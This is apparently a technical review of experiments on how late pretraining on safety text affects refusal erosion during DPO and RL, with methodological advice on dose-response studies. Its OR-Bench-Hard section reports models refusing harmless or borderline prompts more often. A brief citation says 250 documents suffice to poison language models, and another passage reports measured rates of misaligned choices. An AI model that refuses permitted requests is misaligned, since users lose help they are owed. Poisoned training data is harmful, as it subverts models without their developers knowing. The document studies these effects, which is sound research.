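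DPO aimed at general helpfulness can wear away refusals as a side effect. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found an independent sign of this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, whose safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. To measure the loss, Lu and colleagues define

R_b(θ) = the share of prompts in test b that model θ refuses,
E_b(c) = R_b(branch c after SFT) − R_b(branch c after the next stage),
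P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c).

E is refusal erosion, the number of percentage points of refusal that a branch loses. P is protection, the number of points by which branch c loses less than the web branch, which is the control arm. Writing out the last line splits protection into two parts:

P_b(c) = [final refusal of c − final refusal of web] + [starting refusal of web − starting refusal of c].

A branch can therefore earn protection by ending higher or simply by starting lower, so the starting points need checking.

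The tests were AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. A script counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. The main results leave out the 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that overlapped with the safety corpus.

### Alike after SFT, different after DPO

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the harmful prompts and the safety branch 88.2%. A seventh model, which went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT, refused 87.6%. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate then fell during DPO.

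| Test | No window | Web | Safety | Protection (web minus safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%. Of the 8.2 points of protection, 6.9 come from the safety branch ending higher and 1.3 from its starting lower. XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts but accounts for about two-thirds of the average. On the other two tests, protection averages a little over 4 points.

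Web text also gave some protection compared with no window. The learning rate may be part of the reason. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which retrained a variant of OLMo 2 1B, notes that the learning rate stays roughly constant early in the original cosine schedule. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how models learn to generalise properties, used a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to compare checkpoints of this model. Lu and colleagues trained their windows at 7.45 × 10⁻⁵. If the original rate at 49 billion tokens was near 4 × 10⁻⁴, every model with a window also had a short phase of training at a much lower rate, somewhat like annealing, which the model without a window did not have.

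Each result averages three random seeds for SFT, DPO and evaluation, but each branch apparently had only one training run for its final window.

Lu and colleagues compared the safety branch with each of the other five before DPO and found no significant difference in refusal. Three seeds per branch are too few to detect small differences, though, and their joint test of all six branches gives F = 3.3, slightly above the usual 5% threshold of about 3.1 for 18 models. The branches' similar scores on other tests are weak evidence that they were alike, because models can easily tie on a test that none of them can do. After SFT, the safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. After DPO, the web and safety branches scored 17.0% and 16.8% on the strictest count for IFEval.

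### The same difference under reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues also trained the web and safety branches with reinforcement learning after SFT. They used GRPO, in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The first task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. Both branches began near zero and reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, respectively. During this training, the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. The second task was to combine given numbers to reach a target. Both branches reached about 40% accuracy, and their refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

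The equal accuracy rules out the explanation that the safety branch kept more refusals because it learned less. For DPO, Lu and colleagues found that the weight changes in one seed were almost the same size in both branches.

They also repeated DPO with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. The web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety branch lost 6.8. Both lost less than before because this run was much shorter, but the safety branch again lost about a quarter less than the web branch.

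### What the tests after SFT may have missed

Lu and colleagues describe the lasting effect of the final window as a difference that no benchmark run after SFT detects. That is true of the benchmarks they ran, but their refusal tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and recorded only whether the reply was a refusal. A model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply therefore gets the same score as one that is almost certain to refuse.

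Let m(x) be the logarithm of how many times more probable a refusal is than an answer to prompt x. In a simplified picture, greedy decoding produces a refusal whenever m(x) is above zero. If DPO lowers m by the same amount d on every prompt, then

E = the share of prompts for which 0 < m(x) ≤ d.

Two assistants might both refuse 88 of 100 prompts, but one might have 32 refusals with margins close enough to zero to flip, and the other 24. The same update would then produce roughly the observed erosion. This is only a possible explanation, since Lu and colleagues don't report these margins. Estimating them by sampling many replies to each prompt after SFT would take little compute.

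*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found a hidden difference of this kind in robot control. Checkpoints of a robot controller that succeeded about equally often on a single attempt performed differently after reinforcement learning. The chance of at least one success in many attempts predicted the outcome better. Robot control is very different from refusals, but the result shows that checkpoints that tie on one test can differ on another test available before the next stage.

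The weights might also differ in how well they withstand small changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that its late change of optimiser, applied to a checkpoint of the same OLMo 2 1B model, also cut by 40% the damage from storing the weights in 4 bits. A short late phase can evidently make this model more robust in general. It is unknown whether safety text has a similar effect.

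### Did it have to be safety text?

The DCLM and mathematics windows gave no more protection than web text. The normative window helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. The normative corpus contains more explicit refusal language than the safety corpus, so the safety branch probably didn't keep its refusals just because it had trained on phrases like "I'm sorry". Lu and colleagues suggest that harmful scenarios followed by critiques prepare the model in some deeper way, but acknowledge that their word counts can't establish this.

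The synthetic education window fits that account less well. It contained educational passages with no special focus on safety, yet it gave strong protection on XSTest and some on BeaverTails. After DPO, this branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Three seeds are too few to prove that the two are equal, but the result is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the other four branches gained "little or no protection". Safety text gave the most consistent protection across the three tests, but other kinds of text may also work.

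The obvious addition would be a branch trained on ordinary instructions and replies for its final 500 million tokens. It would take no more compute than the others, and would show whether training on such replies makes refusals easier or harder to wear away.

### Safety text first or last

To test placement, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same data in opposite orders. One trained on 500 million tokens of DCLM and then 500 million tokens of safety text, and the other trained on the safety text first. Both then went through SFT and DPO as before. The table shows how many points refusal fell during DPO.

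| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

Putting the safety text last reduced the average loss by 15 points. Both branches saw the same text and the same number of tokens, so the amount of safety data can't explain the gap. The learning rate probably can't either, if both windows used the same settings. In Liu and colleagues' code grid, by contrast, a later start meant a much lower learning rate. The order test is therefore an unusually clean comparison of placement, although its data are not assistant-style.

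However, the two placements are only 500 million tokens apart in a run of 50 billion, or about 1% of training. The test shows that 500 million tokens of web text are enough to remove most or all of the advantage of safety text that came just before them. It doesn't compare the end of pretraining with the beginning or the middle.

It also lacks a branch with two windows of DCLM, which would show whether the earlier safety text had any lasting effect. The branch that ended on DCLM lost 44.2 points on BeaverTails, more than the web branch (33.0) or the model with no window (36.7). Ending on DCLM may therefore be harmful in itself, which could explain part of the 15-point gap.

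The order test can be reconciled with the evidence for early exposure if refusals depend on the relevant text still being in the mix just before SFT. When Sam and colleagues or Tice and colleagues introduced their data early, they kept them in the mix until the end, whereas in the order test other text replaced the early safety text.

### Two ways to shrink the dose

Lu and colleagues reduced the relative dose in two ways. They either started the 500-million-token window from later checkpoints or shortened the window that started from the 49-billion-token checkpoint. In the table, protection is the average for safety text over the three harmful tests, including the overlapping prompts, which is why the first value is 9.1 and not 8.2.

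| Tokens before the window | Window | Relative dose | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4.001 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | a clear effect |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | almost none |

They conclude that relative dose determines the size of the effect, because protection fades in both series as relative dose falls. The agreement is suggestive, but each series also changes something else.

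In the first series, the model also grows more mature, which leaves less loss of refusals for safety text to prevent. At 4 trillion tokens, the web branch still refused 85% of the harmful prompts after DPO, compared with about 57% at 49 billion. Even if it had refused everything after SFT, it could have lost only 15 points. If safety text still prevented a quarter of the loss, as it did in both DPO runs at the early checkpoint, it would save less than 4 points. Much of the fall from 9.1 points could therefore happen even if safety text prevented the same share of the loss. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since the safety branch at 4 trillion tokens finished slightly below the web branch.

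The finished OLMo 2 1B assistant also lost little safety after SFT. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, its safety score fell from 93.2 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 used different tests and its own training data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the large safety loss at 49 billion tokens isn't typical of a fully trained model.

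The middle value in the first series is also very uncertain. Protection at 504 billion tokens averaged 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across three seeds. A rough 95% interval runs from −8 to 14 points, which includes both no effect and the full effect seen at 49 billion.

The learning rate may complicate the series further. *Latent Taxonomies* used one fixed rate for all its starting checkpoints so that their position on the original schedule wouldn't affect the results. But switching to a fixed rate is a different change for early checkpoints than for late ones. If Lu and colleagues used 7.45 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, it was probably a steep drop from the original rate at 49 billion tokens, but a much smaller one at 4 trillion, where the cosine schedule had already greatly lowered the rate.

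The second series avoids these problems because every branch starts from the same checkpoint, but the number of tokens falls together with the relative dose. A 5-million-token window has a hundredth of the tokens of the full one, covers a small part of the safety corpus, and gives the optimiser far fewer steps if the batch size stays the same. It might fail because 5 million tokens are too few to teach a model anything lasting, however much pretraining it has had. The effect would then weaken because of the model's maturity in the first series and too little training in the second, and the agreement between the two at similar relative doses would be partly a coincidence.

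Training the 504-billion-token checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of safety text would help separate these explanations, because it would restore the relative dose to 1% in a model further into pretraining. If protection depends on relative dose, it should return to near its original level, at least as a proportion of the refusals lost. But the safety corpus has only 219 million distinct tokens, so the run would need about 23 passes over it, or a lot of new text.

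Lu and colleagues designed another experiment to test repetition, and it also adds a point to the second curve. They trained a branch on a single pass of the safety corpus, which is 219 million tokens, or about 0.45% of prior training. Its average loss of refusal was 24.4 points, compared with 23.6 for the full safety window and 32.8 for web text in the same set of runs. Less than half the tokens gave about nine-tenths of the protection. Repeated data evidently don't account for the main result, and the curve seems to be flattening well before 500 million tokens. The web window still had 500 million tokens, so this comparison doesn't hold the length of training fixed.

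### Refusing harmless requests too

Some of the protected refusals were unhelpful. Lu and colleagues tested the branches on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains safe or borderline prompts that a cautious model may wrongly refuse, such as a question about which limescale removers are dangerous to mix with bleach. After DPO, the safety branch refused more of these prompts than the web branch. In a separate set of replies, it had kept 13.5 points more of its refusals on this test than the web branch. That gap was larger than on AdvBench (3.1) or BeaverTails (5.6) and about the same as on XSTest's unsafe prompts (13.2).

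To check the phrase-matching script, they scored the same replies with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals from their meaning. They report average protection of 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with the script, but those averages cover five tests, including OR-Bench-Hard, where more refusal is a fault. On the three harmful tests used for the main result, the averages are 6.2 and 7.3. The effect is real by either method, but smaller than the five-test averages suggest. WildGuard's scores also showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the branches' replies were, so the extra refusals didn't clearly make the assistant safer.

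The safety branch was also slightly less capable, averaging 40.2% after DPO on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 41.1% for the web branch. The 0.9-point gap was already there after SFT, so it comes from the final window. Sam and colleagues saw no such drop when they mixed safety data into the rest of pretraining. Their models averaged 37.2% on ordinary benchmarks with safety data from the start and 36.1% without any. A window made up entirely of safety text may lower scores because it replaces all the general text.

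### A second model family

Lu and colleagues repeated the web and safety branches on Pythia-1B, starting from about 50 billion tokens. DPO lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 84.3% to 59.0% in the web branch, a drop of 25.3 points, and from 79.6% to 69.1% in the safety branch, a drop of 10.5. Protection was therefore 14.8 points, compared with 8.2 for OLMo. Unlike the OLMo branches, however, these weren't level after SFT. Almost a third of the protection, 4.7 points, comes from the safety branch's lower refusal rate before DPO, and the other 10.1 points come from its higher rate afterward.

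Lu and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence, not a full replication, which seems right. It makes the OLMo result less likely to be an accident of one run, but Pythia-1B is just as small as the OLMo model and was just as early in its training, so it can't show whether the effect would appear in a large, fully trained model. Encouragingly, and unlike in OLMo, the two Pythia branches refused almost the same share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts (37.8% and 37.7%), so keeping more refusals of harmful requests doesn't always mean refusing more harmless ones.

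## How to read a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots an outcome, such as the number of SFT examples a model needs, against the amount of some kind of data in its training. When Lu and colleagues reduced the dose of safety text in two different ways, the effect seemed to follow relative dose both times. A set of runs can support different conclusions depending on the unit of dose, what the control arm already contains, how the outcome is tested, and how large a difference can be and still count as no effect.

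### Units of dose

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens of general text and then on a last stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 5% is chat. Those 5 billion tokens of chat are 5% of the last stage, a relative dose of 0.5%, and 0.45% of all pretraining. The largest of these percentages is 11 times the smallest, so someone who compares one team's share of a stage with another team's share of all pretraining could mistake equal doses for very different ones.

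If N tokens of training come first, followed by a stage of L tokens with mixture weight w, then

tokens = wL,
relative dose = wL / N,
share of all pretraining = wL / (N + L).

Relative dose is defined only when other training data come before the chat data. If chat is in the mix from the first token, N is zero and the relative dose is undefined. A comparison of early and late placement therefore has to use the number of chat tokens or their share of all pretraining tokens.

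Choosing a unit also implies a claim about what determines the effect. If the effect depends on relative dose, a model with ten times as much earlier training needs ten times as many chat tokens for the same effect, but if it depends on the number of chat tokens, the original number is enough. Four runs can distinguish these claims, and the table gives the relative dose in each.

| Earlier training | 10 million tokens of chat | 100 million tokens of chat |
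|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The two runs at 0.1% should give similar results if the effect depends on relative dose, while the runs in each column should give similar results if it depends on the number of tokens. For some harmful data, the absolute amount seems to matter more than the share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to affect models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the documents' share of training tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% over that range.

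A token count also leaves out repetition. Five billion tokens of chat may all be different, or they may be 50 million tokens that the model sees a hundred times. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares training on repeated and fresh solutions in reasoning adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. After further training on instructions, adapters trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost more accuracy than those trained on fresh ones. The difference averaged 39.7 percentage points (range 12.6 to 61.1) under harsh further training and 14.7 points under a gentler version.

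The pattern was less clear for a synthetic skill in the same study. The drilled model lost 29.9% of its accuracy after the gentler training. A model that had seen 4,480 problems once lost 23.4%, but one that had seen the drilled model's 579 problems with a new solution each time lost 33.4%. Adapters may also behave differently from a whole model in pretraining. Still, the results are a good reason to report both the number of distinct tokens and the number of passes.

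The learning rate complicates the count further. One way to allow for it is to weight each token by the rate at which the model saw it:

D_η = Σ_t (η_t / η_max) n_t,

where n_t is the number of assistant-style tokens in training step t, η_t is the learning rate at that step and η_max is the peak rate. A billion tokens at the peak rate count as a billion. At a tenth of the peak they count as 100 million, and if the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero while the model sees them, they count as 500 million. The sum makes it easy to notice when a late arm received its data at a very low rate, as in Liu and colleagues' code grid.

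D_η is only a heuristic, though. It gives the thousandth example of a polite reply as much weight as the first, although the model has less left to learn from it. Common optimisers also rescale each update using recent gradients, so the size of a step isn't proportional to the amount of chat in the batch. And D_η doesn't account for anything that happens afterwards, including later text that may overwrite what the model learned. In the mathematics experiments with a constant learning rate, the late and the spread-out doses had the same weighted total, yet the late dose gave a lower loss. Very different values of D_η therefore suggest that a comparison is unfair, but it can also be unfair when the values are equal.

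### What a dose of zero contains

The control arm trains on ordinary web text, which already includes assistant-style text such as forum answers, help pages and FAQs. If b is the share of assistant-style text in the general corpus and d is the small share the experimenters add, the model trains on a share of roughly b + d, but the graph shows only d. When each further example teaches less than the one before, a high b makes the effect of d look small.

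Since late 2022, b has also included the output of chatbots. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that it trained its V3-Base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says it didn't deliberately put such data into the cooldown. Liu, Chen and colleagues called this model "nearly pure" because it so rarely answered a bare question. But a model can learn from many chatbot answers and still not produce one without a template, so V3-Base's behaviour is evidently a poor guide to what its corpus contained.

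DeepSeek doesn't say how many such answers there were. V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so if they made up 0.01% of the corpus, they would total about 1.5 billion tokens. That is more than the 1.1 billion tokens of Tulu 3 that the Olmo team added on purpose.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how much AI text of any kind is on the web. They ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. They corrected for detector errors using error rates estimated from labelled texts and from pages collected before 2022. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022 and reached about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early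 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

This finding isn't an estimate of b, because it counts pages instead of tokens and includes product descriptions and edited news stories that answer no request. The share of assistant-style text could be far smaller. But the finding does mean that the 0% arms of two experiments can contain quite different amounts of assistant-style text. Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both used C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl, so their controls contain human questions and answers but practically no chatbot output. A control built from a 2026 crawl could contain plenty of both.

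The amount of AI text in a training set also depends on which web pages are chosen. Visokay and colleagues put the share of AI text at 11.6% for pages on the best-connected domains and 27.5% for pages on the least connected. They also found less of it on government and university sites than on .com sites. A filter that favours university sites would probably reduce the amount of AI text. The Olmo team's filter was trained to prefer pages that resemble helpful replies, which might increase it.

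They also cite a count by Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even with such a plateau, the AI share of a whole crawl could still rise, because a crawl also holds older pages, and newer ones gradually outnumber them.

Text written before chatbots existed still contains questions and answers. The corpus for TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from before 1914, includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates and 39 million of London court proceedings, together about 0.43% of the whole. Luo and colleagues trained on the corpus 2.59 times, so the model saw about 500 million tokens of debate. A strict count would leave these debates out, because few ministers answer a question the way an assistant would. But Luo and colleagues used Hansard, the record of those debates, for some of their tuning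 dialogues, copying the assistant's replies word for word from the speeches. On a loose count, the background share in this corpus is about four times the relative dose of Tulu 3 and Flan in Olmo 3.

Later material can also get past a date cutoff. The team behind talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, filtered out documents with signs of later origin, but *Introducing talkie* reports that the model still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks involve facts rather than chat, but they show how hard it is to keep a corpus clean. Post-training also reintroduced the influence of modern assistants, since the last round of SFT used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version responded in listicles after reinforcement learning.

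These models can't serve as the zero-dose arm for a modern model, because they differ from it in much more than their share of chat data. In the talkie team's tests, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text, or about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. The talkie model also scored lower than its modern counterpart on knowledge tests, and about half of that gap disappeared when the team removed questions that a reader in 1930 couldn't have answered.

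Filtering a modern corpus keeps much more fixed, but it has side effects. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to make a corpus with little discussion of AI, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. They replaced the flagged pages by repeating some of the pages they had kept, so the run of 500 billion tokens contained 453.5 billion distinct ones. Their filtered model was therefore trained on more repeated text as well as less text about AI. Removing question-and-answer pages would create a similar problem and would also remove the information those pages contain about subjects like plumbing or medicine. A useful comparison run would drop the same number of pages at random and refill the corpus in the same way.

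Filters miss some assistant-style data. If 1% of a corpus is assistant-style and a filter finds 95% of it, the 0.05% of the corpus that it misses is 500 million tokens in a trillion-token run. A realistic aim is a low background of known size. Experimenters could run a classifier over the control corpus, estimate the classifier's error rates as Visokay and colleagues did, and report b + d along with d.

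### Practice with the test format

Assistant-style data often resemble benchmark questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effect of training a model on the kind of question in a benchmark, but not on the actual questions. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report instruction data in pretraining, scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute.

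The group then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this fine-tuning, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

The newer models' lead also depended on the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, newer models did no better when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. They were clearly ahead when the same answers were listed as lettered options. Someone who added question-and-answer data to pretraining and tested only with lettered options could easily mistake skill at picking a letter for knowledge of science.

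The remedy is to give every arm the same practice with the test format before comparing scores. Tice and colleagues did this by putting multiple-choice questions into the mid-training of all their models. This works well when the format is separate from what is being measured. For example, a model can practise choosing between A and B on geography questions, then take a test about deception.

Practice before testing works less well for alignability, because practicing for a test of instruction following is just SFT. Enough of it could remove the difference that the experiment was meant to find. It is better to test each arm before and after the practice, and to treat the amount needed to close the gap as a finding. The MMLU result gives a rough estimate of that amount for a different test. On average, matching the newer models' gains took at most three passes over 30 million tokens of practice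 questions. Thirty million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, but about 40 times the size of LIMA's training set, even before counting the extra passes.

### Ceilings, floors and flat curves

After heavy SFT, every arm may score about the same regardless of its pretraining data. Comparing two base models only at that point shows how well each can perform, but not how much fine-tuning it needs to get there. Very damaging training can instead push every arm's score close to zero. In the synthetic task from *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, harsh further training left every model with less than half a percent accuracy, which was too low to reveal differences in durability.

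A flat curve can also come from testing only large doses. Suppose that the share of the full benefit a model gets from a total exposure x is

f(x) = x / (x + h),

where h is the exposure that gives half the benefit. If h is 0.005%, then exposures of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% give 95%, 98% and 99.5% of the benefit. Plotted together, the three points look flat, and a reader might decide that the data hardly matter. In fact nearly all of the effect happens below the lowest dose tested.

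A control with no assistant-style text would correct the mistake, because it would get none of the benefit. But if the control corpus has a background of 0.05% assistant-style text, the control gets 91% of the benefit, and the curve looks nearly flat from "zero" to 1%. Fixing this requires a corpus with a lower background, since more runs of the same design wouldn't help.

It helps to space doses by factors of ten and keep lowering the dose until the result matches the control. Experimenters can also test each arm at several points during SFT, while their results still differ, and not only at the end. They should choose the SFT learning rate separately for each base model to avoid the difficulty Marin ran into. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) did this for checkpoints from three open models, keeping the rate that gave each checkpoint the best result on the fine-tuning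 task. For a fair comparison, every arm needs the same set of candidate rates.

### When "no significant difference" means little

Researchers who claim that a late dose reproduces an early one need evidence that the results are close. A test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because it shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. With few measurements, the data are usually compatible with large differences too.

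Luo and colleagues' IFEval results are a good example. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on 263 prompts. Partly on this basis, they call its instruction following "broadly comparable" to that of existing historical models. If two models each satisfy about 15% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

√(2 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 263) = 0.031,

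or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval then reaches about 6 points in each direction. One model could really be 6 points better than the other, on scores of about 15, without the test detecting it. Pairing the two models' results prompt by prompt might narrow the interval somewhat.

In an equivalence test, researchers start from the opposite assumption, that the two schedules differ by an amount that matters, and test whether the data rule this out. They need to set a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. When they are comparing the number of SFT examples needed, a ratio is the natural choice. For example, a developer might accept up to 25% more examples in return for a much simpler pretraining run.

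Let g = ln(N_late) − ln(N_early), where each N is the number of SFT examples needed to reach the target score. A margin of 25% means that the ratio of the two numbers must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so Δ = ln 1.25 = 0.22. If ĝ is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the schedules count as equivalent only when both

(ĝ + Δ) / SE > t and (Δ − ĝ) / SE > t,

where t is the usual one-sided 5% threshold. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for g to lie between −Δ and Δ.

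Suppose repeated pretraining runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in ln N, or about 20%. With three runs per schedule, the interval extends 0.35 on each side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside the margin even if the two averages are identical. With eight runs per schedule, it extends 0.18 on each side, and the test succeeds if the averages are within about 5% of each other.

Showing that two schedules are equivalent requires several separate pretraining runs of each. Repeating only SFT shows how much SFT varies, but not how much the results would change if another model were pretrained on the same schedule. Most experiments on assistant-style data have one pretrained model per condition, so even identical scores couldn't establish that two schedules are equivalent. Researchers should also fix the equivalence margin before they see the results and check that both schedules beat the control,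 since two useless doses would easily pass an equivalence test.

### An invented experiment

The numbers in this example are invented. A team pretrains small models on 100 billion tokens each. The learning rate stays constant for the first 95 billion tokens and falls over the last 5 billion. Those last 5 billion are ordinary text in every arm. The team replaces 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of all pretraining tokens with chat. It puts the chat in the first 10 billion tokens (early), spreads it evenly over the first 95 billion (throughout), or puts it between 85 and 95 billion (late).

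The outcome is the number of SFT examples a model needs to score 60% on an instruction-following test. Lower is better. Each entry is the geometric mean across eight pretraining runs, with the SFT learning rate chosen separately for each condition.

| Share of all pretraining | Tokens of chat | Early | Throughout | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 4,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
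| 0.1% | 100 million | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 billion | 1,600 | 900 | 900 |

The top row is a single control group, repeated in three columns because a dose of zero has no placement. At 0.01%, placing chat early doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, spreading it throughout reduces the number by only 200, and placing it late halves it. At 1%, spreading chat throughout and placing it late work equally well, and placing it early is still worse.

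The effect of placement therefore depends on the dose, which statisticians call an interaction. Raising the dose from 0.1% to 1% divides the requirement by 2.2 when the chat is spread throughout, but only by 1.1 when it comes late. If dose and placement acted independently, these two factors would be equal. Their ratio, 2.0, measures the strength of the interaction. A team that tested only the 1% dose would correctly report that late placement has no advantage over spreading at that dose, while a team that tested only 0.1% would correctly report that it halves the tuning requirement there.

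The most interesting comparison is between 0.1% late and 1% throughout. The late models saw a tenth as much chat and need 1,000 SFT examples instead of 900. With the same spread between runs as before, the 90% interval for the ratio is 0.93 to 1.32. The interval includes 1, so the difference isn't significant, but it extends past 1.25, so the result doesn't show that the schedules are equivalent. The small late dose did nearly as well on average but might need up to a third more SFT. At 1%, the late and spread-out schedules do pass the equivalence test, with a ratio of 1 and an interval from 0.84 to 1.19.

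The late column also flattens between 0.1% and 1%. The model may have learned everything that chat in pretraining can teach it, or reaching 60% on this test may require about 900 examples of something the chat doesn't cover, in which case a larger dose wouldn't help further. Repeating the analysis with other target scores would help to distinguish these explanations. Showing that the schedules produce equally durable assistants would also require a second outcome, measured after further training.

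Matching the number of tokens matters a lot here. Suppose the team had kept the mixture weight at 1% wherever they placed the chat. The spread-out models would have seen nearly a billion tokens of chat and needed about 900 examples, while the late ones would have seen 100 million and needed 1,000. Late placement would have looked slightly worse, although in the table it is never worse than spreading the same amount. Real comparisons of placement often have unequal doses, including those by Liu and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues.

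Such an experiment takes a lot of compute, because the ten conditions require 80 pretraining runs, or 8 trillion tokens in all. The late models can branch from the control runs at 85 billion tokens, which reduces the total to about 6 trillion. Branching also makes the comparison between late chat and the control more precise, because each pair of models shares most of its training history. Comparisons with the early models don't become more precise, because those models are separate runs from the beginning.

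### Sufficiency and cause

If adding 100 million tokens of assistant-style data late in pretraining made a model easy to align, the experiment would show that such a dose can be enough, but not that it explains why released models are easy to align. The cause might instead be background text on the web, ordinary prose, or a much larger dose that the developer never disclosed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer evidence on both sides of this distinction. They fine-tuned the older models on task practice, which raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The newer models had led by similar margins, 7 and 19 points, so practice is evidently enough to create such a lead. The lead also vanished when all the models got the same practice, so practice during pretraining plausibly caused it. But the group couldn't afford to retrain the newer models without that data, so the lead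 may instead have come from some other advantage that practice can also make up for.

To establish the cause, researchers need a removal arm, which repeats a developer's recipe with ordinary text in place of the assistant-style data. Tice and colleagues tested both removing and adding documents about AI behaviour. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%. Neither result could have been predicted from the other. The removal suggests that existing writing about AI accounted for about 14 points of the original rate. The addition shows that new documents can lower the rate by 36 points, regardless of what had produced it.

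A removal arm can also mislead if two sources teach the same thing. Suppose that either background questions and answers on the web or a late dose of chat would be enough to make a model easy to align. Removing only one would then change nothing, so the removed data would seem unimportant. Testing for this takes four runs: with both sources, with only the web background, with only the late dose, and with neither. If only the last model is hard to align, either source is sufficient and neither is necessary.

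The run with neither synthetic instructions nor web questions and answers is the hardest to arrange, because it needs a corpus with almost no questions and answers. ByteDance's two Seed-OSS base models don't include such a run. Only one was trained on synthetic instructions, but both were trained on web pages that contain questions and answers. If both models needed the same amount of SFT, the synthetic instructions might have been useless, or the web pages might already have taught both models the same things.
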